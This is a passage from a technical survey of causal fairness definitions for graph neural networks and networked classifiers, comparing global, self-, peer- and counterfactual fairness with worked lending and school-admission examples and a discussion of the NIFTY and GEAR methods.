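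$$P\big(\hat{Y}(0) \neq \hat{Y}(1)\big) \le 2\,\big[p_1(1-p_0) + p_0(1-p_1)\big]$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the approval rates under the two settings. Chikahara and colleagues add a penalty on this bound during training and report only a slight loss of accuracy. But the bound is loose for ordinary approval rates. It reaches zero only if the lender approves everyone or no one. If the lender approves 10% of applicants under both settings, the bound is 0.36, and if it approves half, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

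Per-degree equality, which compares nodes with the same number of contacts, is a compromise. It fits existing tools, since one exposure mapping that Bhadra and Schweinberger describe already records how many contacts a person has and how many of them are treated. It needs more data than the global definition, because each average covers fewer borrowers and few people may have the largest numbers of contacts. It can also miss opposite effects that cancel out among people with the same number of contacts. For instance, after two rounds of summing, a borrower's score also depends on how many contacts their contacts have.

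### Scores that change without changing a decision

The definition applies to whatever the classifier outputs, which can be a score or a decision. Take the lender that uses only the borrower's own income, and let the background term be +5 or −5 with equal probability, as before. Scores are then 0.25 or 0.35 if everyone has $s=0$, and 0.65 or 0.75 if everyone has $s=1$. The gap in average scores is always 0.4, but the gap in approvals depends on the threshold:

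| Minimum score for approval | Approved if everyone has $s=0$ | Approved if everyone has $s=1$ | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.2 or 0.8, every score changes but no decision does. A lender therefore passes if it defines $h$ as the decision, which seems right if the score determines only approval, but wrong if the lender also uses it to set interest rates or credit limits. The pass is also fragile, since lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 creates a gap of 50 percentage points without changing any score.

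Equal average scores do not guarantee equal decisions. In the star, the average score is the same under both interventions. But with a threshold of 0.55, the lender approves the three leaves if everyone has $s=0$ and nobody if everyone has $s=1$, so the approval rate falls from 75% to zero.

Requiring the scores to have the same distribution under the two interventions deals with both problems. The same share of borrowers is then above any threshold the lender might choose. For independent individuals, Chikahara penalizes differences between the two distributions during training, using the maximum mean discrepancy. This measure of distance between distributions is zero only when they are identical, provided the function comparing individual scores is suitably chosen.

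In the running example, this repair reduces accuracy no more than equalising average scores does, because the attribute moves all scores up by the same amount. In general, it also restricts the spread of the scores, which can reduce accuracy. For the lender with a threshold of 0.8, it would force changes to scores that currently affect nobody's loan. It also takes more computation, because the standard way to calculate the discrepancy compares scores in pairs, and two sets of 30,000 scores have 900 million cross-pairs. Chikahara developed a version that needs less computation partly for this reason.

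Requiring equal score distributions would detect the difference in the star example, where the scores are 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 under one intervention and all 0.5 under the other. But if two borrowers swap scores of 0.4 and 0.6, the distribution stays the same, and only a per-node requirement would detect the change.

### Ties that would themselves change

The definition keeps the ties fixed, but experiments with other treatments show that networks can change in response to an intervention. *Endogenous Interference in Randomized Experiments* (Gao, 2024) revisits a trial by Prina that offered savings accounts to a random half of the female household heads in 19 Nepalese villages. The number of financial links barely changed, from 328 to 329, but only 73 of the original links remained.

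Links between two households without an offer fell from 91 to 70, while links between two households with offers rose from 94 to 104. This comparison is more informative than the turnover alone, which does not prove that the accounts had an effect because links also come and go without them.

Changes in people's ties can also reverse the expected result of an intervention. Gao describes an experiment at the US Air Force Academy that put low-ability students in squadrons with high-ability peers to try to raise their grades. The low-ability students' grades fell instead, perhaps partly because they had found more study partners and friends among themselves.

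In the running example, though, changing ties would not alter the total effect of 0.4 unless some borrowers lost all their contacts. If everyone has $s=1$, the share of a borrower's contacts with $s=1$ is 1 whoever those contacts are, and if everyone has $s=0$, it is 0. If 20% of borrowers had no contacts when everyone has $s=1$, and their share then counted as zero, the average score would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the total effect would fall to 0.34.

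The effect of changing one person's attribute is more sensitive. Gao splits it into a direct part and a part that works through changed ties. Suppose changing a borrower's $s$ from 0 to 1 leads them to choose different contacts, which raises the share of their contacts with $s=1$ by 0.2. The borrower's score then rises by 0.1 directly and by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 through the new contacts.

Changing ties matter more for a classifier that aggregates incomes, as with the business club that rejected an applicant because of race. Suppose race affects nobody's income, so with fixed ties the total effect is zero and the lender passes. Now let the ties respond. The club's two founders, who earn 60 and 70, know each other in any case. The applicant, who earns 40, joins them if admitted, and otherwise stays with two old contacts, who earn 20 and 30 and also know each other. Nobody else applies. With weights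 of 0.6 on own income and 0.4 on the contacts' average, the lender computes these values:

| Borrower's income | Value if everyone has the race that the club rejects | Value if everyone has the race that it admits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 | 24 | −2 |
| 30 | 30 | 26 | −4 |
| 40 (applicant) | 34 | 50 | +16 |
| 60 | 64 | 58 | −6 |
| 70 | 66 | 62 | −4 |
| Average | 44 | 44 | 0 |

The lender still passes, although the applicant's value depends heavily on race. If the applicant also kept the two old contacts, admission would raise the applicant's value by 8 but lower the average to 43.6. The original verdict correctly describes what the lender's formula does on the existing network, but it is wrong if the complaint is that the lender rewards people for contacts that others were denied because of race. To detect that, the lender must both let the ties change in response to the intervention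 and examine individual borrowers. Per-degree equality does not help, because the intervention changes how many contacts people have.

The total effect is still defined when ties respond to the intervention. *Experimentation on Endogenous Graphs* (Wang, Bakhitov and Coey, 2024) treats each tie as an outcome of the intervention and still compares everyone treated with no one treated. The difficulty is learning how the ties would change. The paper shows that standard estimators are biased if the analyst treats the observed ties as fixed. In its simplest example, treatment creates a tie but has no effect on the outcome $y$, and a standard estimator gives an average effect of $y$ instead of zero.

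*Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data* (2026) regards the treatments and the network as one joint assignment. This requires the observed covariates to account fully for who gets treated and who is connected to whom. For race, that would mean recording everything that affects both friendships and finances. Ma and colleagues instead generate counterfactual versions of the network and train the model to represent nodes similarly in all of them.

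Like Gao, Wang and colleagues rely on a record of the network from before the intervention. A lender can obtain such a record for a savings account, but not for an attribute that people have had since birth.

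## Separating a person's own attribute from the neighbours' attributes

A classifier can pass the global test because the effect of people's own attributes cancels the effect of their neighbours' attributes. In *Your Neighbor Matters*, Yang and colleagues prevent this by requiring each effect to be zero by itself. Write $\tau(a,b)$ for the average output over all nodes when an intervention gives each node in turn the attribute $a$ and gives a share $b$ of its neighbours $s=1$. Self-fairness requires that a person's own attribute makes no difference while the neighbours' attributes stay fixed:

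$$\tau(1,b) = \tau(0,b)$$

Peer-fairness requires that the neighbours' attributes make no difference while the person's own attribute stays fixed:

$$\tau(a,b) = \tau(a,b')$$

Their paper's formal definition uses the two names this way, though one passage swaps them. Yang and colleagues also train classifiers with a penalty on each gap.

Every average covers the whole network. For example, $\tau(0,1)$ includes borrowers who actually have $s=1$ and uses the scores they would get if they had $s=0$ and all their contacts had $s=1$. If people two or more steps away can affect a score, the intervention has to set their attributes too.

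In the running example, $\tau(a,b) = 0.3 + 0.1a + 0.3b$. The own effect is 0.1 and the peer effect of changing all contacts' attributes is 0.3, so the lender fails both requirements.

### Passing both tests implies passing the global one

The global criterion of Dai and colleagues compares $\tau(1,1)$ with $\tau(0,0)$. Subtracting and adding $\tau(0,1)$ gives

$$\tau(1,1) - \tau(0,0) = [\tau(1,1) - \tau(0,1)] + [\tau(0,1) - \tau(0,0)].$$

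The first bracket is the own effect among people whose neighbours all have $s=1$, which self-fairness requires to be zero. The second is the peer effect on people with $s=0$, which peer-fairness requires to be zero. A classifier that meets both requirements therefore has a total effect of zero.

A lender can pass the global test and fail the other two, as happens in the star network of the previous section, where a hub knows three leaves. Changing one borrower's attribute from 0 to 1 lowers that borrower's score by 0.3. Changing the contacts' attributes from 0 to 1 raises the hub's score by 0.6 and each leaf's by 0.2, an average of 0.3. These effects cancel on average, which is why the average score in that section was the same under both interventions.

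This can also happen without cancellation between own and peer effects. The lender that penalised mixed contacts, with an expected score of $0.6 - 0.8\,m_i(1-m_i)$, ignores the borrower's own attribute and so satisfies self-fairness. A peer-fairness audit detects the penalty if it covers partial exposures, but misses it if it compares only $b=0$ with $b=1$.

Self-fairness and peer-fairness are still averages over people, so opposite effects on different people can cancel in them too.

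### Scoring people relative to their neighbours

In the earlier linear model, a borrower's feature is $x_i = \alpha s_i + \beta m_i + \varepsilon_i$, and the lender gives weight $w_0$ to that feature and $w_1$ to the contacts' average. The total effect is zero if $w_1 = -w_0$, meaning the lender scores people on how far their feature is above or below their contacts' average.

Now let everyone have $d$ contacts, and change one borrower's attribute from 0 to 1. The borrower's own feature rises by $\alpha$. The borrower is one of the $d$ neighbours of each contact, so each contact's feature rises by $\beta/d$, and the contacts' average rises by the same amount. The own effect is

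$$w_0\left(\alpha - \frac{\beta}{d}\right),$$

and the peer effect is minus this amount, since the two must add up to zero. With $w_0 = 0.01$, $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 30$, the number of contacts determines even the sign:

| Contacts per borrower | Own effect | Peer effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |

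With three contacts, the lender passes all three tests by coincidence, because a borrower's attribute raises each contact's income by the same amount as it raises the borrower's own. In general, a lender with a linear formula on this kind of network can pass both separate tests only if $\alpha = \beta/d$, $\alpha = -\beta$, or both weights are zero. Otherwise it must stop using income or first subtract the part of income that the attributes caused, which is $10s_i + 30m_i$ in this example.

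Class rank in schools is a similar case. Suppose a university compares each applicant's mark with the average mark of the applicant's classmates, and teachers give 10 extra points to pupils of the race they favour. A pupil's race affects nobody else's mark. If every pupil belonged to the favoured race rather than none, all marks would rise by 10 and nobody's relative mark would change. But if only one pupil's race changed to the favoured one, that pupil would gain 10 points relative to the same classmates. The university's comparison therefore passes the global test but fails self-fairness.

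Comparing pupils with their classmates does remove the unearned advantage between segregated schools, but leaves it in place within mixed ones. If one school has only favoured pupils and another has none, their average raw marks differ by 10, while their average relative marks are the same.

For a mixed class, self-fairness is the better test, because any rule that awards a fixed number of places passes the global test. If the university admits two pupils from every class of 20, it admits 10% of pupils whether all of them are favoured or none are, so the total effect is zero. The effect stays zero even if the university openly admits favoured pupils first and uses marks only to choose among pupils of the same race.

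### When the own effect depends on the neighbours

Under that openly discriminatory rule, the average chance of admission depends on the pupil's race and the classmates' race together:

| | No classmate is favoured | Every classmate is favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil is not favoured | 10% | 0% |
| Pupil is favoured | 100% | 10% |

Being favoured raises a pupil's chance by 90 percentage points among classmates who are not favoured, and by 10 points among classmates who are. The total effect of zero is therefore 10 − 10 if the calculation goes through the top right cell, and 90 − 90 if it goes through the bottom left one. Both are correct. The earlier proof used the first route, and the second is

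$$\tau(1,1) - \tau(0,0) = [\tau(1,0) - \tau(0,0)] + [\tau(1,1) - \tau(1,0)].$$

The own effects in the two versions differ by $\tau(1,1) - \tau(0,1) - \tau(1,0) + \tau(0,0)$, which measures the interaction between own and neighbours' attributes. This interaction is −0.8 for the university and zero for the lender in the running example, so the lender's split is the same in both versions.

Interaction can also make a classifier look fair to an auditor who always starts from the same baseline. Suppose a lender gives everyone a score of 0.5 and adds 0.4 only if the borrower and all the contacts have $s=1$. If everyone starts at $s=0$, changing only the borrower's attribute or only the contacts' attributes has no effect, but changing them all has a total effect of 0.4. If an auditor measures the peer effect on people with $s=0$, the own and peer effects add up to the total only when the own effect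 is measured with the contacts at $s=1$. Requiring both equalities for every $a$ and $b$ avoids the problem.

### Assigning the attribute at a given rate

In most real networks people know members of both groups, so baselines of all or none are unusual. Hudgens and Halloran's 2008 definitions for vaccine trials use a policy that treats a chosen share of each group at random. Let $\mu(a;p)$ be the average score of a person with attribute $a$ when the policy gives $s=1$ to a share $p$ of the group, and let $\mu(p)$ be the average over everyone. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* writes out the four effects for infection risk. Here they are for scores, with the signs reversed so that a positive effect means a higher score. The last column applies them to the running example in large groups, when the rate rises from $p=0.2$ to $q=0.5$:

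| Effect | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $\mu(1;p) - \mu(0;p)$ | 0.10 |
| Indirect | $\mu(0;q) - \mu(0;p)$ | 0.09 |
| Total | $\mu(1;q) - \mu(0;p)$ | 0.19 |
| Overall | $\mu(q) - \mu(p)$ | 0.12 |

The total effect in this table applies to a person whose own attribute changes as the rate rises. The overall effect is smaller because most people's attributes do not change. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* proves that the overall effect is a weighted average over three kinds of people. Here, 20% have $s=1$ at both rates and 50% have $s=0$ at both rates, and both groups gain 0.09 from other people's changes. The remaining 30% switch and gain 0.19, so the weighted average is 0.12. If the rate rises from 0 to 1, everyone switches, and the total and overall effects both equal $\tau(1,1) - \tau(0,0)$. Global interventional fairness therefore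 means that the overall effect between those two rates is zero.

The direct effect in this scheme can be nonzero even if nobody's own attribute matters. Suppose four borrowers all know each other, exactly two of them have $s=1$, and the expected score is $0.3 + 0.3m_i$. A borrower with $s=1$ has one contact out of three with $s=1$ and scores 0.4, while a borrower with $s=0$ has two and scores 0.5. The direct effect is therefore −0.1, but only because fixing the number of people with $s=1$ gives the two kinds of borrower different contacts. In a group of 101, the difference shrinks to 0.003. *Interpretation of the individual effect under treatment spillover* notes that several researchers have doubted for such reasons whether the "direct effect" always has a causal meaning.

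Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, use a definition without this flaw. It changes one person's attribute, leaves everyone else's as the random draw made it, and averages over draws:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E\big[\hat{Y}_i(s_i=1;\, S_{-i}) - \hat{Y}_i(s_i=0;\, S_{-i})\big]$$

Here $S_{-i}$ stands for the randomly drawn attributes of everyone but $i$. Their average indirect effect adds up what the same change does to everybody else:

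$$\text{AIE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i} E\big[\hat{Y}_j(s_i=1;\, S_{-i}) - \hat{Y}_j(s_i=0;\, S_{-i})\big]$$

In the running example these are 0.1 and 0.3 at every rate. The second definition has the advantage of needing only one rate, whereas the indirect effect of Hudgens and Halloran compares two.

Hu and colleagues prove that if each person gets $s=1$ independently of the others, ADE + AIE equals the rate at which the expected average score changes as everyone's probability of $s=1$ rises equally. The expected average score is linear in each person's probability, so its slope in that probability is the expected change in the sum of all scores when that person's $s$ changes from 0 to 1, divided by $N$. Adding these slopes over all people gives ADE + AIE.

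### Effects received and effects passed on

Peer-fairness concerns how the neighbours' attributes affect a person, while the AIE concerns effects that run outward, from one person to others. Bhadra and Schweinberger's indirect effect is also outward. *Inward and Outward Spillover Effects of One Unit's Treatment on Network Neighbors* (2025) defines inward and outward effects separately.

The star network shows how much a person's effect on their contacts (the outward effect) can differ from their contacts' effect on them (the inward effect). In the running example, the scores are $0.3 + 0.1s_i + 0.3m_i$. The hub is each leaf's only contact, so changing the hub's attribute raises the three leaves' scores by 0.3 each, or 0.9 in total. Changing a leaf's attribute raises the hub's score by only 0.1. The inward effect is 0.3 for everyone if all their contacts change. Both effects average 0.3 per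 person because they are sums over the same pairs of people. But if the auditor first averages over each person's contacts, the outward effect is 0.15 and the inward effect is 0.25.

When a borrower complains about being judged by other people's attributes, the relevant effect is the inward one. The outward effect shows whose attributes most affect other people's scores.

The two also differ if effects are not additive. Suppose the lender adds 0.4 only when the borrower and all contacts have $s=1$. Changing one contact then affects the score only if the borrower and all the other contacts have $s=1$. When few people have $s=1$, the AIE is therefore close to zero, but setting $s=1$ for all the contacts of a borrower with $s=1$ can still raise the score by 0.4.

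Bhattacharya and Sen (2025), in *Causal inference under interference*, define an inward effect that lies between these extremes. It is the change in an untreated person's expected outcome when everyone else's treatment is decided by a coin flip instead of nobody else being treated. In the running example, the inward effect is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Adding the direct effect of 0.1 gives 0.25, which is less than the total effect of 0.4 because coin flips give $s=1$ to only half of the contacts on average.

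### A fairness test based on random assignment

Let $A(p)$ be the average score when each person independently gets $s=1$ with probability $p$. A lender could require $A(p)$ to be flat at the share of people who actually have $s=1$, or at every rate. Since the slope is ADE + AIE, the total effect is

$$A(1) - A(0) = \int_0^1 \big[\text{ADE}(p) + \text{AIE}(p)\big]\,dp.$$

Requiring a flat curve is stricter than the global criterion, which requires only that this integral be zero. For example, if everyone has four contacts, the lender that penalises mixed contacts has $A(p) = 0.6 - 0.6\,p(1-p)$. The average score falls from 0.6 at a rate of 0 to 0.45 at one half, then returns to 0.6 at a rate of 1. The slope is −0.36 at a rate of 0.2, where the lender clearly fails, but zero at 0.5. An auditor who tests only at the actual share would therefore pass this lender in a population split evenly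 between the groups.

The neighbourhood-relative classifier produces a flat curve because its average direct effect (ADE) and average indirect effect (AIE) cancel, so its average score is the same at every rate. The same is true of the university with a fixed number of places. A test based on random assignment therefore detects these cases only if it also requires the direct effect to be zero.

When a person's own attribute interacts with the neighbours' attributes, the average direct effect depends on the population, because it averages over the neighbours' attributes. Hu and colleagues work through a design in which a share $\rho$ of clusters of size $m$ each have exactly one treated member, and the rest have none. Suppose the clusters are households of five, and having $s=1$ raises a borrower's score by 0.3 if another member of the household has $s=1$ and lowers it by 0.2 otherwise. The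 first effect has weight $\rho - \rho/m$ and the second has weight $1 - \rho + \rho/m$. If half of the households have a member with $s=1$, the average direct effect is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0, and the classifier passes a test that requires this effect to be zero. If a quarter do, the effect is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.10, and the same classifier fails.

Hu and colleagues consider this dependence on the rate largely unavoidable without a model of how people affect each other. In one of their examples, the indirect effect changes sign as the rate rises. If each person has 100 neighbours, the example's formula gives an effect of about −0.04 at a rate of 10%, 0.5 at 50% and −0.4 at 90%.

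Computing the averages can also be difficult. Bhattacharya and Sen study a model in which people's outcomes influence each other, and give evidence that no fast algorithm can compute the direct effect for every pattern of influence. They provide fast methods for two kinds of network, including dense networks, where people have very many ties. This difficulty does not arise for the lenders here because their borrowers affect each other only through their attributes. An auditor who knows the equations can therefore draw random attributes and calculate the scores.

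Independent assignment also removes homophily, which matters if own and neighbours' attributes interact. Suppose the expected score is $0.3 + 0.1s_i + 0.1m_i + 0.2s_i m_i$, so that the own effect is $0.1 + 0.2m_i$. Assigning $s=1$ with probability one half gives everyone an expected own effect of 0.2. In the two towns described earlier, the average share of contacts with $s=1$ is 0.68 for people with $s=1$ and 0.32 for people with $s=0$, so their own effects average 0.236 and 0.164 respectively. To find these averages, an auditor has to keep the contacts' actual attributes and change one person's attribute at a time.

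## Counterfactual definitions for each individual node

Self-fairness and peer-fairness can be satisfied when effects on different people cancel out. Counterfactual definitions rule this out by comparing each node's output with the output the same node would have had under different attributes. These definitions differ in whose attributes they change and what else can change as a result.

### Flipping the attribute in the input

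An early definition of this kind comes from Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, which also introduces a training method called NIFTY. It concerns the encoder, the part of a graph neural network that turns a node's data into a representation. The encoder is counterfactually fair if, for every node $i$,

$$\text{ENC}(i) = \text{ENC}(\tilde{i}),$$

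where $\tilde{i}$ is the same node with its sensitive attribute flipped and everything else held constant. "Everything else" includes the node's other features, its ties and the data of all other nodes.

Both lenders in the running example pass this test. Neither uses $s$ as an input, so flipping $s$ while holding incomes constant changes no score. The total effect is still 0.4, because the attributes affect scores through income. The definition detects only direct use of the attribute. Agarwal and colleagues mark their flip measure as not applicable to a rival method that cannot take the attribute as an input.

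The definition flips one node's attribute, but Dong and colleagues describe NIFTY as flipping every node's attribute at once. Flipping them all can detect some use of the contacts' attributes, but Ma and colleagues point out that the contacts' influences may cancel. For example, if exactly one of a borrower's two contacts has $s=1$, flipping both leaves the share of contacts with $s=1$ at one half, so a lender that scores the borrower on that share would give the same score.

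NIFTY trains the encoder to give similar representations to the original network and to altered copies, some with flipped attributes and others with noisy features or missing ties. It also rescales the weights, which gives a bound on how far a flip can move a representation:

$$\lVert \text{ENC}(\tilde{i}) - \text{ENC}(i) \rVert \le \prod_{k=1}^{K} \lVert W_a^k \rVert$$

Here $W_a^k$ is the matrix of weights on the node's own representation in round $k$ of message passing. The rescaling makes each factor equal to 1, so the bound is 1, which is the size of the flip. The rescaling therefore prevents the network from amplifying the flip but does not make the difference small. The proof also treats the neighbours' representations as unchanged. After one round, however, those representations depend on the flipped attribute, and in the second round the neighbours pass some of its effect back to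 the node.

In experiments, the method reduced the share of predictions that changed when a node's attribute was flipped. On a graph of 1,000 German bank clients, this share fell from 21.36% to 1.12% for a graph convolutional network (GCN), and the demographic parity gap fell from 41.94 to 15.08 percentage points. On a graph of credit-card users, the share fell from 2.04% to 0.63%, but the parity gap went from 10.76 to 12.40 points, a change within the variation between runs. These results show that a model can give groups positive predictions at very different rates even when flipping a node's attribute changes few predictions, although the difference in rates is not itself a causal effect.

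### Every node under every assignment

Graph counterfactual fairness, which Ma and colleagues proposed in response, changes everyone's attributes and lets features and ties respond. An encoder satisfies it if, for every node $i$,

$$P\big((Z_i)_{S \leftarrow \mathbf{s}'} \mid X=\mathbf{X}, A=\mathbf{A}\big) = P\big((Z_i)_{S \leftarrow \mathbf{s}''} \mid X=\mathbf{X}, A=\mathbf{A}\big)$$

for all $\mathbf{s}' \neq \mathbf{s}''$ in $\{0,1\}^n$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. $Z_i$ is the representation of node $i$, $\mathbf{X}$ contains everyone's observed features, including the sensitive attributes, and $\mathbf{A}$ records the observed ties. The subscript $S \leftarrow \mathbf{s}'$ means that the whole network receives the assignment $\mathbf{s}'$. The encoder then reads the features and ties that would have resulted.

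Take the lender that looks only at the borrower's income, where income is $10 + 10s_i + 30m_i + u_i$ and $m_i$ is the share of contacts with $s=1$. A borrower with $s=0$ earns 30 and has two contacts, one of whom has $s=1$. Since 30 = 10 + 15 + $u_i$, the background term is 5. Keeping it fixed gives the borrower's score under every assignment:

| Share of contacts with $s=1$ | Score if the borrower has $s=0$ | Score if the borrower has $s=1$ |
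|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 (actual) | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Applied to scores, graph counterfactual fairness requires all six numbers to be equal. The NIFTY criterion compares the actual 0.50 with itself.

This lender could comply by subtracting $10s_i + 30m_i$ from each income and scoring borrowers on what remains, which is 10 plus the background term. A lender that aggregates contacts' incomes could adjust those the same way, as long as the ties are fixed. If the attribute affects the ties, averaging the contacts' background terms is no longer enough, because the attribute then affects whose terms are averaged. Graph counterfactual fairness therefore detects the effect of the business club's rejection on the applicant, which the global criterion does not.

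The definition applies to representations, which makes it stricter than a requirement on predictions. If the representation has the same distribution under every assignment, so does any prediction based on it alone, but predictions can have the same distribution even when the representation does not.

### How GEAR works

Ma and colleagues also propose a training method for this definition, called GEAR. It has four steps for each node $i$:

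1. **Select a neighbourhood.** Personalised PageRank ranks the other nodes by how often a random walk visits them if it keeps returning to $i$. GEAR keeps a small subgraph of the top-ranked nodes, which in the experiments had 20 nodes including $i$.
2. **Separate the background from the attributes.** A graph variational autoencoder compresses each node of the subgraph into a list of numbers, the embedding. Its decoder learns to rebuild the features and ties from the embeddings and the sensitive attributes. Meanwhile, an adversary tries to predict the subgraph's average attribute from the embeddings, and the encoder learns to prevent this.
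3. **Change the attributes.** In self-perturbation, GEAR flips the attribute of $i$ and decodes the subgraph again. In neighbour-perturbation, it does so with random attributes for the other nodes.
4. **Match the representations.** A second encoder represents $i$ in the original subgraph and in the altered ones, and training penalises the distance between the results.

The penalty in the last step is

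$$L_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[(1-\lambda_s)\, d(z_i, \bar{z}_i) + \lambda_s\, d(z_i, \underline{z}_i)\big],$$

where $z_i$ is the original representation, $\bar{z}_i$ comes from self-perturbation, $\underline{z}_i$ combines the results of the neighbour-perturbations, and $d$ is a distance. The weight $\lambda_s$ was 0.4 in the experiments. GEAR adds this penalty to the usual prediction error.

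The second and third steps correspond to abduction, action and prediction, with the embedding serving as the background term. This works only if the embedding contains everything that the attributes don't affect. GEAR approximates this by removing whatever is statistically related to the attributes, which assumes that nothing else in the model affects the attributes. If birthplace affects both race and income, the adversary will also remove the part of income due to birthplace from the embedding. The decoder may then wrongly treat that part as an effect of race.

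Training also covers few of the assignments in the definition. The 19 other nodes of a subgraph have $2^{19}$ = 524,288 possible assignments, but the experiments used two neighbour-perturbations per node. If all assignments are equally likely, only about one draw in 262,000 gives all 19 nodes the same attribute. GEAR also changes a node's attribute and its neighbours' attributes separately, so if everyone starts with $s=0$, it could miss a lender that rewards borrowers only if they and all their contacts have $s=1$.

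### What GEAR achieved in 2022

To test the method, Ma and colleagues generated a graph of 2,000 nodes from a known causal model. They set $s=1$ for none, half or all of the nodes and measured the share of nodes whose predicted label changed. Including the half-and-half assignment is an advantage over the global criterion, which would miss a penalty for having contacts in both groups. These are some of the results:

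| Method | Share of predictions that changed | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEAR | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.718 |
| Plain GCN | 0.101 | 0.060 | 0.686 |
| NIFTY with a GCN | 0.208 | 0.199 | 0.618 |
| FairGNN | 0.678 | 0.042 | 0.668 |

FairGNN trains against an adversary that tries to predict the sensitive attribute. It had the smallest parity gap of the four, but about two thirds of its predictions changed when the sensitive attributes did.

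It is less clear how much of GEAR's advantage comes from its counterfactuals. A version trained without perturbations changed 1.2% of its predictions, so other parts of the design account for most of the improvement over the plain GCN. The perturbations mattered more on the credit-card graph, where the plain GCN changed 4.2% of its predictions, GEAR without perturbations changed 2.8%, and the full method changed 0.1%.

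The synthetic graph was also an easy test in two respects. A node's features depended only on its own attribute, not on other nodes' attributes. Sharing an attribute raised the odds of a tie by only about 1%, so the intervention hardly changed the ties.

For real data, nobody knows the true counterfactuals, so Ma and colleagues generated them from a simple fitted model. When a person's attribute changes, the model shifts that person's features by the difference between the two groups' averages:

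$$x_i^{CF} = x_i + E[X \mid S = 1-s_i] - E[X \mid S = s_i]$$

It then redraws the ties. The probability of a tie between two people depends on how similar their new features are and on whether they share the attribute. This is reasonable for the bail and credit-card graphs in the test, since Agarwal and colleagues built both by linking similar people.

The feature model is more doubtful. In this model, a contact's attribute never changes a borrower's features, and the group averages can include effects unrelated to a person's own attribute. Suppose incomes in the two towns follow the spillover equation above. The average share of contacts with $s=1$ is 0.68 for borrowers with $s=1$ and 0.32 for the others, so average incomes differ by 10 + 30 × 0.36 = 20.8. The fitted model would change a borrower's income by 20.8 instead of 10 when the borrower's own attribute changes, and by 0 instead of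 30 when the contacts' attributes change.

GEAR's low rates on real data, 0.003 for bail and 0.001 for credit cards, depend on the model that generated the counterfactuals. Ma and colleagues tried several other causal models and reported generally consistent results. But Dai and colleagues later ran a test with a known causal model and found that GEAR's own fairness measure differed significantly from the true total effect.

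### Which definitions imply which

If the ties are fixed and all the definitions use the same causal model and score, graph counterfactual fairness implies self-fairness and peer-fairness, which together imply global interventional fairness.

For the first implication, write $\hat{Y}_i(\mathbf{s})$ for node $i$'s score under the assignment $\mathbf{s}$. Graph counterfactual fairness means that, given the observed data, this score has the same distribution for every $\mathbf{s}$. Averaging over all the data that could have been observed gives

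$$E[\hat{Y}_i(\mathbf{s})] = c_i \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{s},$$

where $c_i$ may differ between nodes but does not depend on the assignment. In $\tau(a,b)$, which averages such expected scores over all nodes, the term for node $i$ is always $c_i$, so

$$\tau(a,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } b.$$

Changing $a$ or $b$ therefore makes no difference, as self-fairness and peer-fairness require. The total effect is also zero, because it is the sum of an own effect and a peer effect, as shown in the previous section.

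Neither implication holds in reverse. The university that compares pupils with their classmates meets the global criterion but fails self-fairness. For the other case, take the star network of one hub and three leaves, and a lender that gives everyone a score of 0.5, adds 0.3 to the hub's score if the hub has $s=1$, and subtracts 0.1 from the score of each leaf that has $s=1$. Changing everyone's own attribute from 0 to 1 changes the average score by (0.3 − 0.3)/4 = 0, and contacts' attributes have no effect. The lender therefore satisfies both self-fairness and peer-fairness, although every borrower's score depends on their own attribute.

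Whether a classifier counts as fair can also depend on whether ties respond to the sensitive attribute or are held fixed. Suppose that $s=1$ raises a person's income by 10 and leads them to follow one more account on a social platform. A lender adds 0.01 to the borrower's score for each unit of income and deducts 0.1 for each account the borrower follows. If ties respond, the two changes cancel for every borrower under every assignment, so graph counterfactual fairness holds. If ties are fixed, the total effect is 0.1 and the lender fails the global criterion.

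### Assumptions about individuals

Individual counterfactuals need stronger assumptions than interventional averages, because two causal models can agree on every intervention and still disagree about what would happen to a particular person. Suppose each borrower $i$ has exactly one contact $j$, the background term $u_i$ is +5 or −5 with equal probability, independently for each borrower, and the lender approves anyone who earns at least 35. Here are two possible equations for income:

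$$\text{income}_i = 35 + u_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{income}_i = 35 + (1 - 2s_j)\,u_i$$

The contact's attribute has no effect in the first model, but in the second, a contact with $s=1$ reverses the borrower's luck. In the second model, a borrower who earns 40 and has a contact with $s=0$ would have earned 30 if the contact had $s=1$, and the lender would have refused the loan.

Both models give each borrower a 50% chance of earning 40 under every assignment of attributes. The lender therefore satisfies self-fairness, peer-fairness and global interventional fairness in both models, but graph counterfactual fairness only in the first. Even an experiment that randomly assigned everyone's attributes could not show which model is correct. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* that we can observe each individual's outcome only under the treatment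 they actually received.

An analyst has to choose between the two models by assumption. A common assumption is that the background term is added to the effect of the attributes, which rules out the second equation and lets the analyst recover $u_i$ by subtraction. An autoencoder's architecture and training also impose an assumption, but it is harder to identify.

Dai and colleagues also encode each node's background and reconstruct its features under the intervention. Their criterion uses only the average prediction, so it requires less of this step. In the example, either model would give the correct total effect of zero. Estimating interventional averages still requires assumptions about common causes and how far interference extends, but not about who would gain and who would lose.

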